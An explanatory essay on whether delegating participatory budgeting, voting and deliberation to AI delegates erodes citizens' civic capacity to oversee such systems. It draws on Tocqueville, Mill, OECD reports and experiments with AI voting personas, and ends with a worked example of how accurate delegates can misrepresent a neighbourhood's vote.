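# Does delegating collective decisions to AI erode citizens' capacity to oversee it?

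## Delegation, civic capacity and oversight

Governments and citizens have begun to delegate parts of democratic decision-making to artificial intelligence. Chatbots advise voters, software summarises the comments that residents send to their councils, and researchers are testing agents that deliberate for people who are absent. One worry is that citizens who delegate decisions may lose, through disuse, the capacity to check these systems, even if the systems decide well.

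A *collective decision* is one that binds a whole group, and participatory budgeting produces such decisions. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) describes it as a process in which all citizens can propose projects for public funding and select among them. In a hypothetical city that has done this every spring for ten years, residents draft proposals for a playground or a bus shelter, argue about them in school halls, and vote, and the city builds the winning projects. A resident who wanted the bus shelter still helps pay for the playground.

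One year the city offers everyone an *AI delegate*, a system that votes, argues or states preferences on behalf of a particular person. The thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) calls such agents digital twins. Most residents accept and answer some questions about what they care about. The delegates settle the budget overnight, and residents get the results by email. *Delegation* here means letting an AI system do part or all of the work of a collective decision, from advising to deciding, and these residents have delegated nearly all of it.

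Suppose that after four years the north side of the city has received nothing. The delegates may have misread what northerners want, or the north may have lost four fair votes. *Oversight* is the work of noticing the pattern, judging which explanation is right and, if the system is at fault, getting it corrected or stopped. *Contestation* is the part of oversight in which people challenge a decision or a system through appeals, courts, the press, protest or votes. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, argue that automation makes contestation harder. Bureaucratic decisions are complex, they argue, but people can follow them and so have some chance of redress. Automated decisions are harder for lay people to follow, and often for experts too, because private firms supply the technology and the data come from many places.

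To do any of this, the northerners need *civic capacity*, meaning the habits, skills, confidence and organisations that let citizens influence collective decisions.

### Degrees of delegation

The imaginary city has gone a long way. It could have stopped earlier, or gone further still.

| Degree | What the AI system does in the city's budget | What the resident still does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to a voter | Suggests projects that fit a resident's priorities | Weighs the advice and votes |
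| Summary of public comments | Sorts thousands of comments for officials | Writes comments and votes |
| Mediation between people | Runs the discussion, or drafts a statement most could accept | Argues, responds and votes |
| Voting for a person | Ranks the projects in the resident's name | Instructs the delegate and may correct it |
| Deciding in place of the public | Picks the projects from predictions of what residents would want | Lives with the result and may complain |

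The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) is the main inventory of what governments actually do. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, prepared it with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. OECD staff collected 50 cases from 22 countries through desk research and sorted them into nine types by the task the software performs. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's policy brief of the same name (2026), fifteen cases are "sense-making", which means finding themes in large amounts of text, nine are virtual assistants and eight are translation tools. The other six types, which include moderation and the facilitation of live discussions, have between two and four cases each.

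None of the nine types covers a system that votes for a citizen or decides for the public. Advice on elections is also missing, but only because the OECD looked at participation outside elections. The sample is a limited guide to how common each use is, because the OECD's staff picked cases they could find, and they warn against generalising from them. *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation*, the report's chapter on risks, classifies 32 of the 50 cases as pilots or ad hoc initiatives.

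A minority of voters already ask AI chatbots for advice on voting. In September 2026, Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). The chatbot would not tell him how to vote but offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose. In other exchanges, chatbots do recommend a candidate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a liberal Democrat asked the chatbot Claude how her vote for mayor could help stop a Republican, Spencer Pratt, and that Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a city council member, Nithya Raman.

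In an October 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 8% of US adults said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections (Van Green, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, 2026). Of those users, 40%, or roughly 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). In an April 2026 Verasight survey of 1,000 US adults, about 63% were not comfortable using a chatbot to help them pick a candidate (*Views on AI in elections*, 2026).

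Summarising comments is the most common use of AI in the OECD's collection, mostly because it saves labour. The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and one that draws 30,000 responses occupies 25 analysts for three months, according to the OECD chapter *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*. In 2024 the city of Cambridge used a tool called Insights to analyse residents' comments on design rules for its northern neighbourhoods, and the council's team estimated that it saved about half the time. A national tool, Consult, was being tested in 2025. It identified themes well in responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, but it struggled to find themes that were missing from its list, and the analysts wanted more control over some steps.

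Cambridge's residents wrote their comments as they would have done anyway, while officials delegated some of their own work to AI. The officials would therefore be the first to lose any skill that fades without practice.

AI mediation has been used in real public processes, usually as a one-off. In 2021 the Chilean Senate and its partners brought 514 Chileans together online for three days to discuss pensions and healthcare. According to the OECD, an automated facilitator named Alice allocated speaking time and prompted quiet participants to speak. This is a lighter form of mediation than that of the Habermas Machine, which also writes the statement on which a group might agree. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine and tested it in a virtual assembly of 5,734 people in the UK.

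The use of AI agents to vote on a person's behalf is still experimental. The clearest working example is a public web platform that Low, Duys and colleagues built to study the idea (*Habermolt*, 2026). Each user's agent learns the user's views from an interview and then takes part in deliberations while the user is away. Agents rank competing statements, and a voting rule picks the winner. By May 2026 the platform had only 159 agents and 140 deliberations, and the winning statements are not decisions of any public body. Researchers have also proposed AI for proxy voting and for "liquid democracy", in which voters may pass their votes to someone they trust. The handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) includes a chapter on both. The OECD mentions agents that citizens own and configure only as a future possibility.

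AI systems already make some decisions about residents. Murray-Rust and colleagues give the examples of welfare decisions and parking fines that start from automatic number plate recognition. But a parking fine applies a rule that a council made. A system that chose the rule, or the budget, by predicting what the public would want would decide much more, and OECD staff treat that as a future danger. Companies can already buy AI "personae" for market research. OECD staff think it highly plausible that tools to simulate citizens will follow soon, and they fear that governments might then see no need to consult real citizens.

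So societies do not pass through the degrees of delegation in order. Advice, summaries and automated decisions about individual cases are in use now, and mediation is used occasionally. AI delegates like those in the imaginary city, and machines that make collective decisions from predicted preferences, exist only in experiments and proposals.

### The parts of civic capacity

Civic capacity has four parts, and it is easy to run them together.

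The simplest mechanism is habit. Residents come to the school hall this spring partly because they came last spring. Political scientists study a narrower version, the *voting habit*, which is the effect of having voted once on the chance of voting again, other things being equal. That qualification matters because last year's voters may vote again only because they are the kind of people who vote. This kind of difference, present before anyone took part, is a *selection effect*, and it complicates almost any comparison between people who participate and people who don't.

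*Civic skills* are abilities used in public life, such as judging a claim, working out the cost of a proposed playground, speaking at a meeting, writing to an official or running a campaign. *Deskilling* is losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work that would exercise it. The city's eighteen-year-olds, who received a delegate with their first vote, are an example of the second case because they never had the skills to lose.

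Civic capacity also includes confidence, which political scientists call *political efficacy*. Internal efficacy is the belief that one can understand politics and take part in it, and external efficacy is the belief that the authorities respond. The OECD measures roughly the two combined, which it calls "political agency", and finds that it is associated with trust in government. Among people who feel they have a say in what the government does, 69% report high or moderately high trust in it, compared with 22% of those who feel they have none.

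Organisation is the part of civic capacity that exists in groups rather than in individuals. It includes neighbourhood associations, unions, parties and parents' groups, along with their contact lists, their money and the members who know which office to call.

Each of these can move while the others stay put. A resident may vote every spring for whichever project is at the top of the list, and so keep the habit with no skill to speak of. A retired campaigner may have the skill and have given up the habit. Confidence can rise without knowledge: Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on behaviour, told NPR that a chatbot may reinforce the way a voter already leans, so that the voter leaves "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". (Batista was speaking of confidence in one's opinions, which is a neighbour of internal efficacy and not quite the same thing.)

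External efficacy can fall for reasons unrelated to citizens' abilities. In the OECD's 2023 survey on trust, fewer than one person in three expected the government to adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation, a lower share than in 2021. People with such low expectations can still know how to write to their government. Citizens' capacity to act also depends on organisation. An association with a paid secretary and a lawyer can take the city to court while its members stay at home, whereas ten thousand annoyed residents with no association may never find out about one another.

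A study of turnout is therefore evidence about habit, but not about skill, confidence or organisation. Similarly, a study of whether chatbot users reason less well is evidence only about skill.

People have power when others need their work, taxes, obedience or military service. This power, called *leverage*, is not part of civic capacity. If a city's residents stop paying taxes, the city cannot pay its staff, even if the residents have forgotten how to draft a petition.

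### The erosion argument

The case against delegation that concerns oversight, and not the quality of the decisions, rests on four claims.

1. Delegation reduces participation. Residents who have delegates stop reading proposals, going to meetings and voting.
2. Participation sustains civic capacity. People keep their habits, skills, confidence and organisations by using them.
3. Oversight of AI needs that capacity. If the delegates go wrong, able and organised citizens have to notice and force a correction.
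4. The loss is hard to reverse. A city that later switches the delegates off does not get its old public life back with them.

The first three claims together imply that delegation weakens oversight of delegation. The city could repair that problem after one bad year if not for the fourth claim, which implies that few residents may still be able to act on the fault by the time the city discovers it.

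Each claim is imprecise. The first depends on whether the AI system votes or only summarises comments, which leaves residents as busy as before. The second could be true of voting habits and false of neighbourhood associations. The third depends on who is supposed to do the overseeing. Murray-Rust and colleagues draw on public administration scholar David Heald's distinction between nominal and effective transparency, under which publishing information achieves little unless somebody outside can understand and use it. Even if the imaginary city published every ranking that every delegate made, someone would still have to read the files, and people disagree about whether that someone must be an ordinary resident or could be an auditor, a judge or a journalist.

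The main positions differ over which of the four claims they accept. People who fear erosion accept them all. Defenders of AI delegates reject the first, at least for the many residents who never came to the school hall. Those residents took no part before, so delegation cannot reduce their participation, and a delegate may give them some voice. A third camp rejects or plays down the third claim, holding that institutions and leverage, more than citizens' skills, keep AI systems in check. People in this camp may still worry, because leverage can shrink too. That possibility is central to *gradual disempowerment*, the hypothesis that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without a sudden takeover.

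People divide less clearly over the second and fourth claims. Anyone who suspects a selection effect will doubt the second, since citizens who take part in politics may already have been capable before they did. Someone could also accept the first three claims but doubt the fourth, thinking the damage is temporary because the city can withdraw the delegates next spring and residents will relearn what they need within a few budget cycles.

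## The case that delegation erodes civic capacity

People who fear that delegation erodes civic capacity start from a claim much older than computers, that taking part in public decisions educates those who take part. On this view, residents who meet to argue over a new playground also get better at debating such decisions. An AI system could give them the playground without that practice.

### What participation is supposed to teach

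The classic example is the American jury. The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville, who had travelled in the United States, called it a free public school that is always open, in *Trial by Jury in the United States Considered as a Political Institution*, a chapter of *Democracy in America* (1835). He thought jurors learned their rights, their country's laws, and how to judge a neighbour as they would want the neighbour to judge them. They learned by listening to the lawyers, the judge and the parties, and by having to give a verdict. He thought civil juries taught more than criminal ones, because few people expect to be prosecuted but anyone can be sued.

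Tocqueville said he did not know whether juries were good for the people in the lawsuit, but he was certain they were good for the jurors. The erosion argument depends on the same distinction, that a way of deciding can be worth keeping for its effect on the people who decide, even if another would lead to better decisions.

The jury is also an imperfect example for critics of AI. Tocqueville's jurors learn from a judge whose intelligence they consider superior to their own, and he thought juries made American judges more powerful for that reason. Some of what jurors learn is therefore deference. An AI adviser might play the judge's part without harm if the residents still had to reach the decision themselves.

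Tocqueville argued in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840) that members of a political association learn how a large group keeps order and how to subordinate their own wishes to a common plan. Politics is a good place for beginners to learn this because, unlike in a business partnership, they risk no money. They can then use these skills for other purposes, such as founding a hospital after having met to oppose a tax.

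The English philosopher John Stuart Mill was more interested in how participation affects people's sympathies. He wrote in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that most people's work is routine and gives them no occasion to think about anyone beyond their own family. A man who sits on a jury or holds a parish office has to weigh interests that are not his own and apply principles that rest on the general good. He usually does this alongside more practised people, who supply him with reasons. Mill thought an Athenian who sat regularly in the assembly and the courts got far more of this education than an English shopkeeper who occasionally served on a jury. In *On Liberty* (1859) he had already argued that citizens should do some public work themselves even where officials would, on average, do it better.

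Two later theorists described other ways that people learn to be citizens. In *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970), which she revisited in her 2011 address *Participatory Democracy Revisited*, Carole Pateman argued that people who have a say in running their own factory come to feel that they can influence politics as well, and get practice in democratic procedure. Benjamin Barber's *Strong Democracy* (1984) argues that citizens who talk, decide and work together learn to listen, and to restate a private want as something that others could also want.

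### The good despot

Mill came closest to the problem of AI when he attacked the idea of a good despot. In *Considerations*, he granted for the sake of argument that an absolute ruler could see everything and govern perfectly, though he thought this absurdly generous. The result, he wrote, would be "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people".

The passivity comes from incentives. Few people think a question through when their thinking will have no effect, so under the good despot the public gradually stops informing itself. The same could happen in the imaginary city once AI delegates settle its budget, because residents would have no particular reason to read the proposal for a new storm drain, even if some still did.

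Mill tied this to self-defence, arguing that a person's interests are secure only when that person is "able, and habitually disposed to stand up for them". In *On Liberty* he argued that if the state ran everything and employed all the ablest people, the public outside would lack the practical experience to criticise or check the bureaucracy, and making it more efficient would worsen the problem. He added that officials stay competent only if equally able people outside their ranks criticise them.

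Mill's argument about bureaucracy, applied to AI systems, is close to the claim that oversight of AI needs civic capacity. But part of his mechanism does not carry over, because a bureaucracy takes talent from the public by hiring able people, while an AI system hires nobody. Able people therefore remain outside the system and may lack only practice.

### Seven deliberative muscles

DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, has applied the educative theory to AI in the most detail. In these assemblies, randomly selected people study a public question and make recommendations. Organisers have run more than 1,000 assemblies and similar forums worldwide. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue that these forums build seven "muscles", capacities that people maintain through practice and lose without it. For each muscle, they list uses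 of AI that do the work for participants and uses that help participants do it themselves.

| Muscle | AI does the work | AI helps people do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection: examining one's own values | Infers a participant's position from demographic data | Asks participants to spell out their values before they meet |
| Reasoning: weighing evidence and expert claims | Weighs the competing views for them | Turns a dense briefing into a podcast or video |
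| Dialogue: listening and giving reasons | Drafts a polished speech that a participant presents as her own | Translates live between languages |
| Vulnerability: sharing feelings and tolerating conflict | Softens harsh words before anyone hears them | Points out an objection that the group has passed over |
| Collaboration: moving from separate views to a shared judgement | Summarises the discussion and tells the group "what you said" | Drafts a summary for the group to revise |
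| Imagination: picturing alternatives | Supplies the futures that the group will discuss | Finds precedents from other places and periods |
| Facilitation: guiding a discussion fairly | Decides who speaks and for how long | Gives a novice facilitator private hints |

Vulnerability is the unusual item on the list, and they defend including it by pointing to Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion, where testimony from people affected by the abortion laws was one of the most consequential moments. They doubt that a simulated witness could have had the same effect. An AI delegate does worst under this scheme because the participant exercises none of the seven muscles.

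Chwalisz and colleagues do not oppose automation in general. They sort it by its cost to the participants:

- **Nearly free.** Transcription, translation, captioning and scheduling save time and remove no work from which a participant would have learned.
- **Costly but sometimes worth it.** A first summary, or a shortlist of the questions that citizens want to put to experts, does some of their work but hands it back for them to challenge. In Esch-sur-Alzette in Luxembourg, a 40-person assembly deliberated in seven languages, and each member got a summary in his or her own language at the end of the day, after a facilitator had reviewed it. (The tool came from Dembrane, a company that one of the four co-authors runs.)
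- **Self-defeating.** If software makes sense of the discussion, facilitates it, or stands in for the encounter with another person, it removes the activity that made the exercise deliberation in the first place.

By this argument, using AI for sense-making, the most common use in the OECD's collection, seems self-defeating. But the setting makes a large difference. Members of an assembly lose practice when software takes over the sense-making they normally do themselves, while Cambridge's residents had no such practice to lose.

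### One evening, with and without conclusions

Chwalisz and colleagues borrow a distinction between *complementary* and *competitive* tools from a 2016 *Nautilus* essay by David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute. The distinction depends on what happens when the tool is taken away. An abacus is complementary because skilled users learn to calculate with an imagined one and no longer need the real thing. A calculator or satellite navigation system is competitive because it makes people more capable while they have it, but without it they are "no better than when we started". The philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET, a technology ethics institute, finds Krakauer's definitions imprecise but offers a reason for the contrast. He argues that a calculator hides its procedure beneath the interface, so users have nothing to reproduce in their heads.

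Suppose sixty residents of the imaginary city spend an evening discussing whether to close a shopping street to cars, and software transcribes what they say. The residents then read the transcript, group the remarks into themes, argue over which themes matter most and write their conclusions. Now suppose instead that a language model writes the conclusions from the same transcript, and the residents read and approve them.

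A year later the city consults them again, and this time the software is down. Residents who wrote their own conclusions will have a slower evening, because somebody has to take notes, but they have already got from sixty opinions to one page and can do it again. Residents who approved the model's conclusions have practised speaking and listening. They have not practised the step from talk to a shared judgement, and the finished page never showed them how the model weighed a shopkeeper's remark against a cyclist's. So transcription passes Krakauer's test and drawing the conclusions fails it. (Strictly, transcription software is a competitive tool for note-taking, since it teaches nobody to take notes. The test gives an answer only once somebody has said which skill is worth protecting.)

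Chwalisz and colleagues call a tool competitive if human capacity degrades when the tool is taken away. Krakauer calls it competitive if the user is then no better than at the start. These definitions give different results for an eighteen-year-old whose first consultation was automated. She had no skill at drawing conclusions to lose, so the tool is harmless by the first definition but competitive by Krakauer's. The erosion argument needs Krakauer's definition because deskilling includes never acquiring a skill.

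All this is reasoning about what would probably happen. Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that many of these technologies have not been tested empirically and that they are classifying them by deduction. Their observations come from facilitators. One told them that clustering ideas into themes "is the heart of the process", and others noticed participants' energy drop when AI took it over. This is some evidence about mood and ownership, but not about whether participants were less able the following year. Chwalisz and colleagues also leave open one hard case, where a tool produces a measurably better recommendation that participants understand but could not have written themselves.

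### Why residents cannot simply say no

Relying on residents to refuse the summary and read the transcript for practice is a weak defence against deskilling, for reasons that Avigail Ferdman, a philosopher at the Technion in Israel, gives in *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (2025). People acquire a capacity slowly, by practising it with others who already have it and think it worth having. Their surroundings also encourage some activities more than others, as a library encourages reading. Ferdman calls surroundings *capacity-hostile* when they narrow the range of activities through which people develop their capacities. The danger is greatest when the narrowing lasts and people stop looking for ways to make up for it. She argues that individuals would have to be "virtuous superheroes", a phrase she takes from Carl Mitcham, to resist such surroundings by willpower.

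Ferdman's main example is a personal assistant that plans its user's days. She grants that handing over a single task, such as scheduling, does no damage, but she worries about the cumulative effect when one system that is always available takes over writing, planning, searching and deciding. Her argument arguably fits politics even better than private life, because people can only practice politics if others take part. A person can still plan her own week when everyone else has stopped planning theirs, but a resident who turns down her AI delegate and goes to the school hall in spring may find no opponents to argue against and no veterans to learn from, because the others chose to use delegates.

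Andrew Sorota, head of research at the Office of Eric Schmidt, adds that people have long been used to deferring to others. In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* he describes a "paradigm of deference", in which citizens state a preference every few years and leave the rest to politicians and experts. AI fits easily into that arrangement. An official first consults an algorithm's recommendation, which then becomes the default and later the rule. Eventually the official seldom overrides it, partly because he has forgotten how. Sorota expects the same of whole societies, where people who let machines decide everyday matters will struggle to take back control when the stakes are highest.

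His historical example is the Soviet Union, where he writes that many citizens could not engage constructively with Gorbachev's more open government after 1985 because they had lost familiarity with democratic deliberation. The example is weaker than it seems, because hardly anyone alive in the Soviet Union in 1985 had ever practised democratic deliberation. If citizens struggled because they lacked the skill, it was mostly one they had never acquired. Their difficulty also came from decades of repression, which is very different from the convenience of an app.

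*Politics Cannot be Simulated*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for technologists, gives the most uncompromising version of this case. It distinguishes *aggregating* preferences, which means collecting what people want and turning it into decisions, from *forming* citizens, which means making people more capable of self-government. Most AI projects for democracy aggregate preferences. Even if they did this perfectly and predicted every citizen's wishes without error, they would not form citizens, according to the essay, because people are formed as citizens by being responsible for a decision's consequences alongside others who must live with them.

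These critics agree about AI delegates but disagree about nearly all milder uses of AI. Sorota praises the Habermas Machine as a tool that augments collective decisions, while Chwalisz and colleagues would hesitate to call its use deliberation because the participants never meet. Sorota also likes AI facilitators that equalise speaking time, whereas DemocracyNext's paper lists rigid speaking times among the harmful uses. The Cosmos essay rejects the hope, central to that paper, that well-designed AI could train citizens. It allows only that AI can make civic life easier to enter, for example by putting a planning document into plain language. Someone can therefore believe that delegation erodes civic capacity and still welcome many uses of AI in public life.

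### Have citizens not delegated almost everything already?

Representative democracy is itself a system of delegation. Most citizens have never drafted a law or set a tax rate, but they have still removed many governments. If delegating to parliaments did not destroy citizens' capacity to remove governments, it is not obvious why delegating a park budget to software would.

Tocqueville thought that elections alone do very little for the people who vote in them. In his chapter on the despotism that democracies should fear, he describes citizens who "shake off their state of dependence just long enough to select their master". Choosing representatives now and then, he argued, would not stop such people from gradually losing the ability to think and act for themselves. He thought people keep that ability by managing small matters, which come up every day and involve everybody. If he had to choose,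 he was inclined to think freedom less necessary in great things than in little ones.

Mill accepted representation for the plainer reason that, in any community larger than a small town, people can take part personally in only minor portions of public business. He therefore wanted every citizen to perform some public function at least occasionally. On both accounts, delegation to parliaments is tolerable because citizens can still get practice through juries, parish offices and local associations. Participatory budgets and consultations are the modern equivalents, and some people now propose to use AI in them. These processes involve little power, but they may provide a large part of the practice that citizens have left.

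Tocqueville predicted that a people governed in its small affairs by a central power would soon become unable to choose its rulers well. Central governments have since taken on far more than he ever saw, yet voters in many countries still vote governments out. Either enough practice in local self-government survived, or checking a government takes less of it than he believed. The Cosmos essay is more pessimistic, arguing that the part of representative government that forms citizens withered long ago and that AI would make the loss harder to undo. But if most of that practice is already gone, AI can erode less of it.

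### Do better skills replace the old ones?

Ferdman recalls Socrates' warning in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing will weaken people's memory. Perhaps it did, but few would give up writing to get that memory back. Chwalisz and colleagues concede that a calculator, though it competes with mental arithmetic, can free its user for harder mathematics. Residents who no longer have to sort comments might likewise learn to question an AI system about its assumptions, which would be a more useful civic skill than sorting.

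Ferdman answers by distinguishing skills from core capacities. A society can give up skills such as basket-weaving, or even computer programming, and take up others. But people need the capacities to know, create, form relationships and exert their will for whatever they take up next, so she argues that losing these is always a cause for worry.

The distinction is sound, but it doesn't settle which category most skills belong in. Formatting a petition is surely a skill people can safely lose. Judging whether a summary is fair to the losing side looks more like a core capacity, but people probably learn it through routine tasks such as writing summaries and hearing the losing side complain. A person who has never drawn conclusions from a discussion is badly placed to check a machine that does. The objection therefore succeeds only where people can learn the new skill without the old one, because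 the residents have then lost nothing they needed for oversight.

### What Mansbridge could not prove

The argument so far rests on the belief that participation educates citizens. In *On the Idea that Participation Makes Better Citizens* (1999), the political theorist Jane Mansbridge wrote that she believed this because it fitted her own experience, but that neither she nor anyone else could prove it. The changes she had in mind are subtle and slow, and social science's tools are too crude to detect them easily.

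DemocracyNext cites more recent studies in which people leave citizens' assemblies with more trust in their fellow citizens and a stronger sense of political efficacy. To support the erosion argument, these studies would have to rule out a selection effect among people willing to spend their weekends in an assembly. They would also have to show gains in the abilities people use to contest decisions, because someone can become more tolerant of her neighbours without getting better at noticing when an algorithm's decision is unfair to them.

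Even clear proof that participation builds skills would not show that people lose those skills when they stop participating. Calling civic capacity a muscle implies that they do. Muscles waste within weeks of disuse, but adults who learned to ride a bicycle as children can generally still ride one. If civic skills are more like cycling, the residents who spent ten springs in the school hall could delegate for years and still know how to fight the city when they had to, but their children, who never learned, would not.

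## The case that AI delegates extend participation

The case for AI delegates starts with people who don't take part, like the majority of residents in the imaginary city who never came to the school hall. In 2023 the Swiss city of Aarau invited residents to distribute 50,000 francs among 33 projects. Only 1,703 of the 14,310 eligible people voted, about 12% (Pournaras, 2025, *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*).

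The other 88% were not voting, so delegates would not reduce their current participation. But a city that offers delegates to everyone also offers them to the 12% who were voting and to people who might have started next year, and some of them might delegate instead of voting themselves.

### A vote on everything

The physicist César Hidalgo proposed in a 2018 TED talk that software agents could take over much of what politicians do. In what he calls *augmented democracy*, people use agents to take part in more decisions, and in finer detail, than they could alone. An election offers voters a few bundles of policies, so someone who likes one candidate's plan for pharmacies and another's plan for taxes has to give up one. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, argue that bundles exist partly to spare voters the effort of judging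 every proposal. An agent could spare them that effort without tying them to a bundle.

*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an agent trained on their opinions, moral intuitions and public spending priorities. The agents would vote on every bill, but citizens would decide how much freedom to give them and could step in on any matter. Lavi compares this to hiring a lawyer, who knows more about the subject than the client but still works for the client.

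Lavi also considers what could go wrong even if the technology worked perfectly. People may give careless opinions when they have no responsibility for carrying them out, which is close to the Cosmos Institute's complaint about simulated politics. The agents would also hold a record of everyone's political views. Lavi replies that people care less about political anonymity than they used to, and would need it less once power was spread so widely. That reply is weak because the records would still exist if power became concentrated again. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* warns that a government turning authoritarian could use the same infrastructure to monitor citizens. Lavi's greatest worry is that only powerful people could install such a system, and it would take away their power.

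Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, add that delegates could join discussions that citizens cannot easily join, either because the discussions are too technical for people without training or because they depend on information that companies and governments cannot readily share. Using confidential information creates a problem for oversight, since a delegate that acted on it could not fully explain its vote to the person it represents.

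### How researchers build and test a delegate

A delegate is useful only if it can predict choices its owner has not made. The Brazilian experiment by Gudiño and colleagues used models that are now old, but it shows the usual procedure clearly.

1. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers visited a website that showed them two policies at a time, and picked the one they preferred. The 67 policies came from the candidates' programmes. The volunteers made 8,719 choices and also reported their age, sex, education, location and political orientation.
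2. The researchers turned each choice into a short text. One described a 26-year-old liberal man with a master's degree in Rio de Janeiro who preferred curbing tax evasion to privatising state companies. They wrote every pair in both orders, because language models can favour an option for its position.
3. They trained the models on the texts from half of the volunteers.
4. The models then predicted the choices of the other half, and the researchers compared the predictions with the real answers.

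The models correctly predicted which of two proposals a person preferred about 70 to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They usually beat a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing people always prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. They could also often predict a choice between two of Lula's proposals, where the bundle rule gives no prediction.

In this test, the models predicted each person's answers from only their demographic profile and politics, without any examples of that person's choices. The 77% therefore measures how well a model predicts what a type of person would choose, which is less than most people would want from a personal representative.

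Predictions can still help to estimate what a whole group wants. The researchers gave each policy a *win rate*, the share of its pairings that it won:

win rate = wins ÷ (wins + losses)

The win rates among a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in the win rates among all 267. When a model trained on those few people also predicted the choices of a fifth of the others, the figure rose to about 75%. The estimates improved further when the models were given some of each person's own choices.

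Combining a few participants' views with model predictions reflects the public's views better than the participants' views alone, which illustrates the argument for delegates. But the models predicted liberals' views better than conservatives', and predicted the views of people with a college education better than those of people without one. If less educated people are also less likely to participate, delegates would serve some of the absent people least well.

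### Standing in for people who stay away

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, tested AI delegates on real votes. They created more than 50,000 personas in 363 voting scenarios drawn from three US presidential elections and Aarau's participatory budget. They gave each persona facts about a real voter, such as age, political interests and, in Aarau, attitudes to different kinds of project, and then had it fill in a ballot.

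How well a persona matched its voter depended heavily on the ballot. Agreement averaged 84.5% in the two-candidate US elections, 28% for a hypothetical vote in a survey in Aarau, and under 6% for the real vote there, which had 33 projects. The language models included GPT-4o mini and others of its generation, so current models may do better. Still, high agreement in a two-candidate election is weak evidence of how a delegate would handle a city budget.

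The personas' winning projects matched people's much better than the individual ballots did, especially under the *method of equal shares*, which Aarau used. This method gives every voter an equal share of the budget, and a project can win if its supporters' shares cover its cost. Averaged over equal shares and a similar rule, the personas' winners agreed about 70% with people's. Agreement was considerably lower under the standard rule, which funds the most popular projects until the money runs out.

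Pournaras presents such voting rules as a safeguard against errors by AI, but the result can also be read less favorably. Under equal shares, cheap projects need few supporters, so many of them win regardless of who fills in the ballots. In Aarau, 84% of the winners stayed the same even when the researchers removed 80% of the voters. If missing voters barely change the outcome, bad delegates will barely change it either, but delegates will also have less distortion from low turnout to correct.

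To find the people whom delegates could help most, Majumdar and colleagues also used survey answers to identify voters who resembled typical abstainers, with little interest in politics, weak digital skills or little trust in institutions. In a group of 252 voters, 126 had low engagement. The researchers removed those voters' ballots, which changed the winners, and then let AI personas vote on behalf of 94 of them. This reversed up to 50% more of the change in the results than when personas voted on behalf of people chosen at random.

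That supports the case for using delegates to represent people who don't vote. But all 126 had voted. The experiment needed people who had, because a prediction about a real abstainer can't be checked against a ballot. So it shows that delegates can represent voters who resemble abstainers on a questionnaire, and whether they can also represent people who stayed at home remains untested here.

Majumdar and colleagues would limit delegates to people who want to vote but face some barrier, and would exclude those who abstain on purpose. They also want delegates to bring people back to voting, so that the delegates are eventually no longer needed. Even someone who fears that delegation erodes citizens' capacity for oversight could accept it on those terms. But the experiment doesn't test whether delegates bring anyone back, and a resident whose delegate votes acceptably every spring may see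 less reason to return.

### How accurate delegates can get a group wrong

If a delegate is right 85% of the time, its mistakes will cancel out across thousands of people only if they favor different outcomes.

Suppose a city must choose between a bus line and a swimming pool. In some neighbourhood of *N* people, the delegates wrongly give *a* bus supporters' votes to the pool and *b* pool supporters' votes to the bus. Then:

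accuracy = 1 − (*a* + *b*) ÷ *N*

error in the neighbourhood's vote share = |*a* − *b*| ÷ *N*

Both kinds of mistake lower accuracy, but they offset each other in the vote share. At 85% accuracy, the vote share can therefore be wrong by anything from 0 to 15 percentage points.

Here is how that could look in the imaginary city, if it had 1,000 residents:

| Part of the city | Residents | Want the bus line | Delegates vote for the bus line | Wrong votes |
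|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 800 | 320 (40%) | 320 (40%) | 120 (15%) |
| North | 200 | 110 (55%) | 84 (42%) | 30 (15%) |
| Whole city | 1,000 | 430 (43%) | 404 (40.4%) | 150 (15%) |

In the south, the delegates make 60 mistakes in each direction, which cancel out. In the north, they cast 28 bus supporters' votes for the pool and make only two mistakes the other way. This flips the north's majority, even though the delegates are equally accurate in both places and the citywide result is off by less than three points.

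The pool would have won anyway, but the records now wrongly show that the north wanted it. A northerner who wanted the bus will conclude that most of her neighbours disagreed with her. She can discover the mistake only by asking them, and she has little reason to ask.

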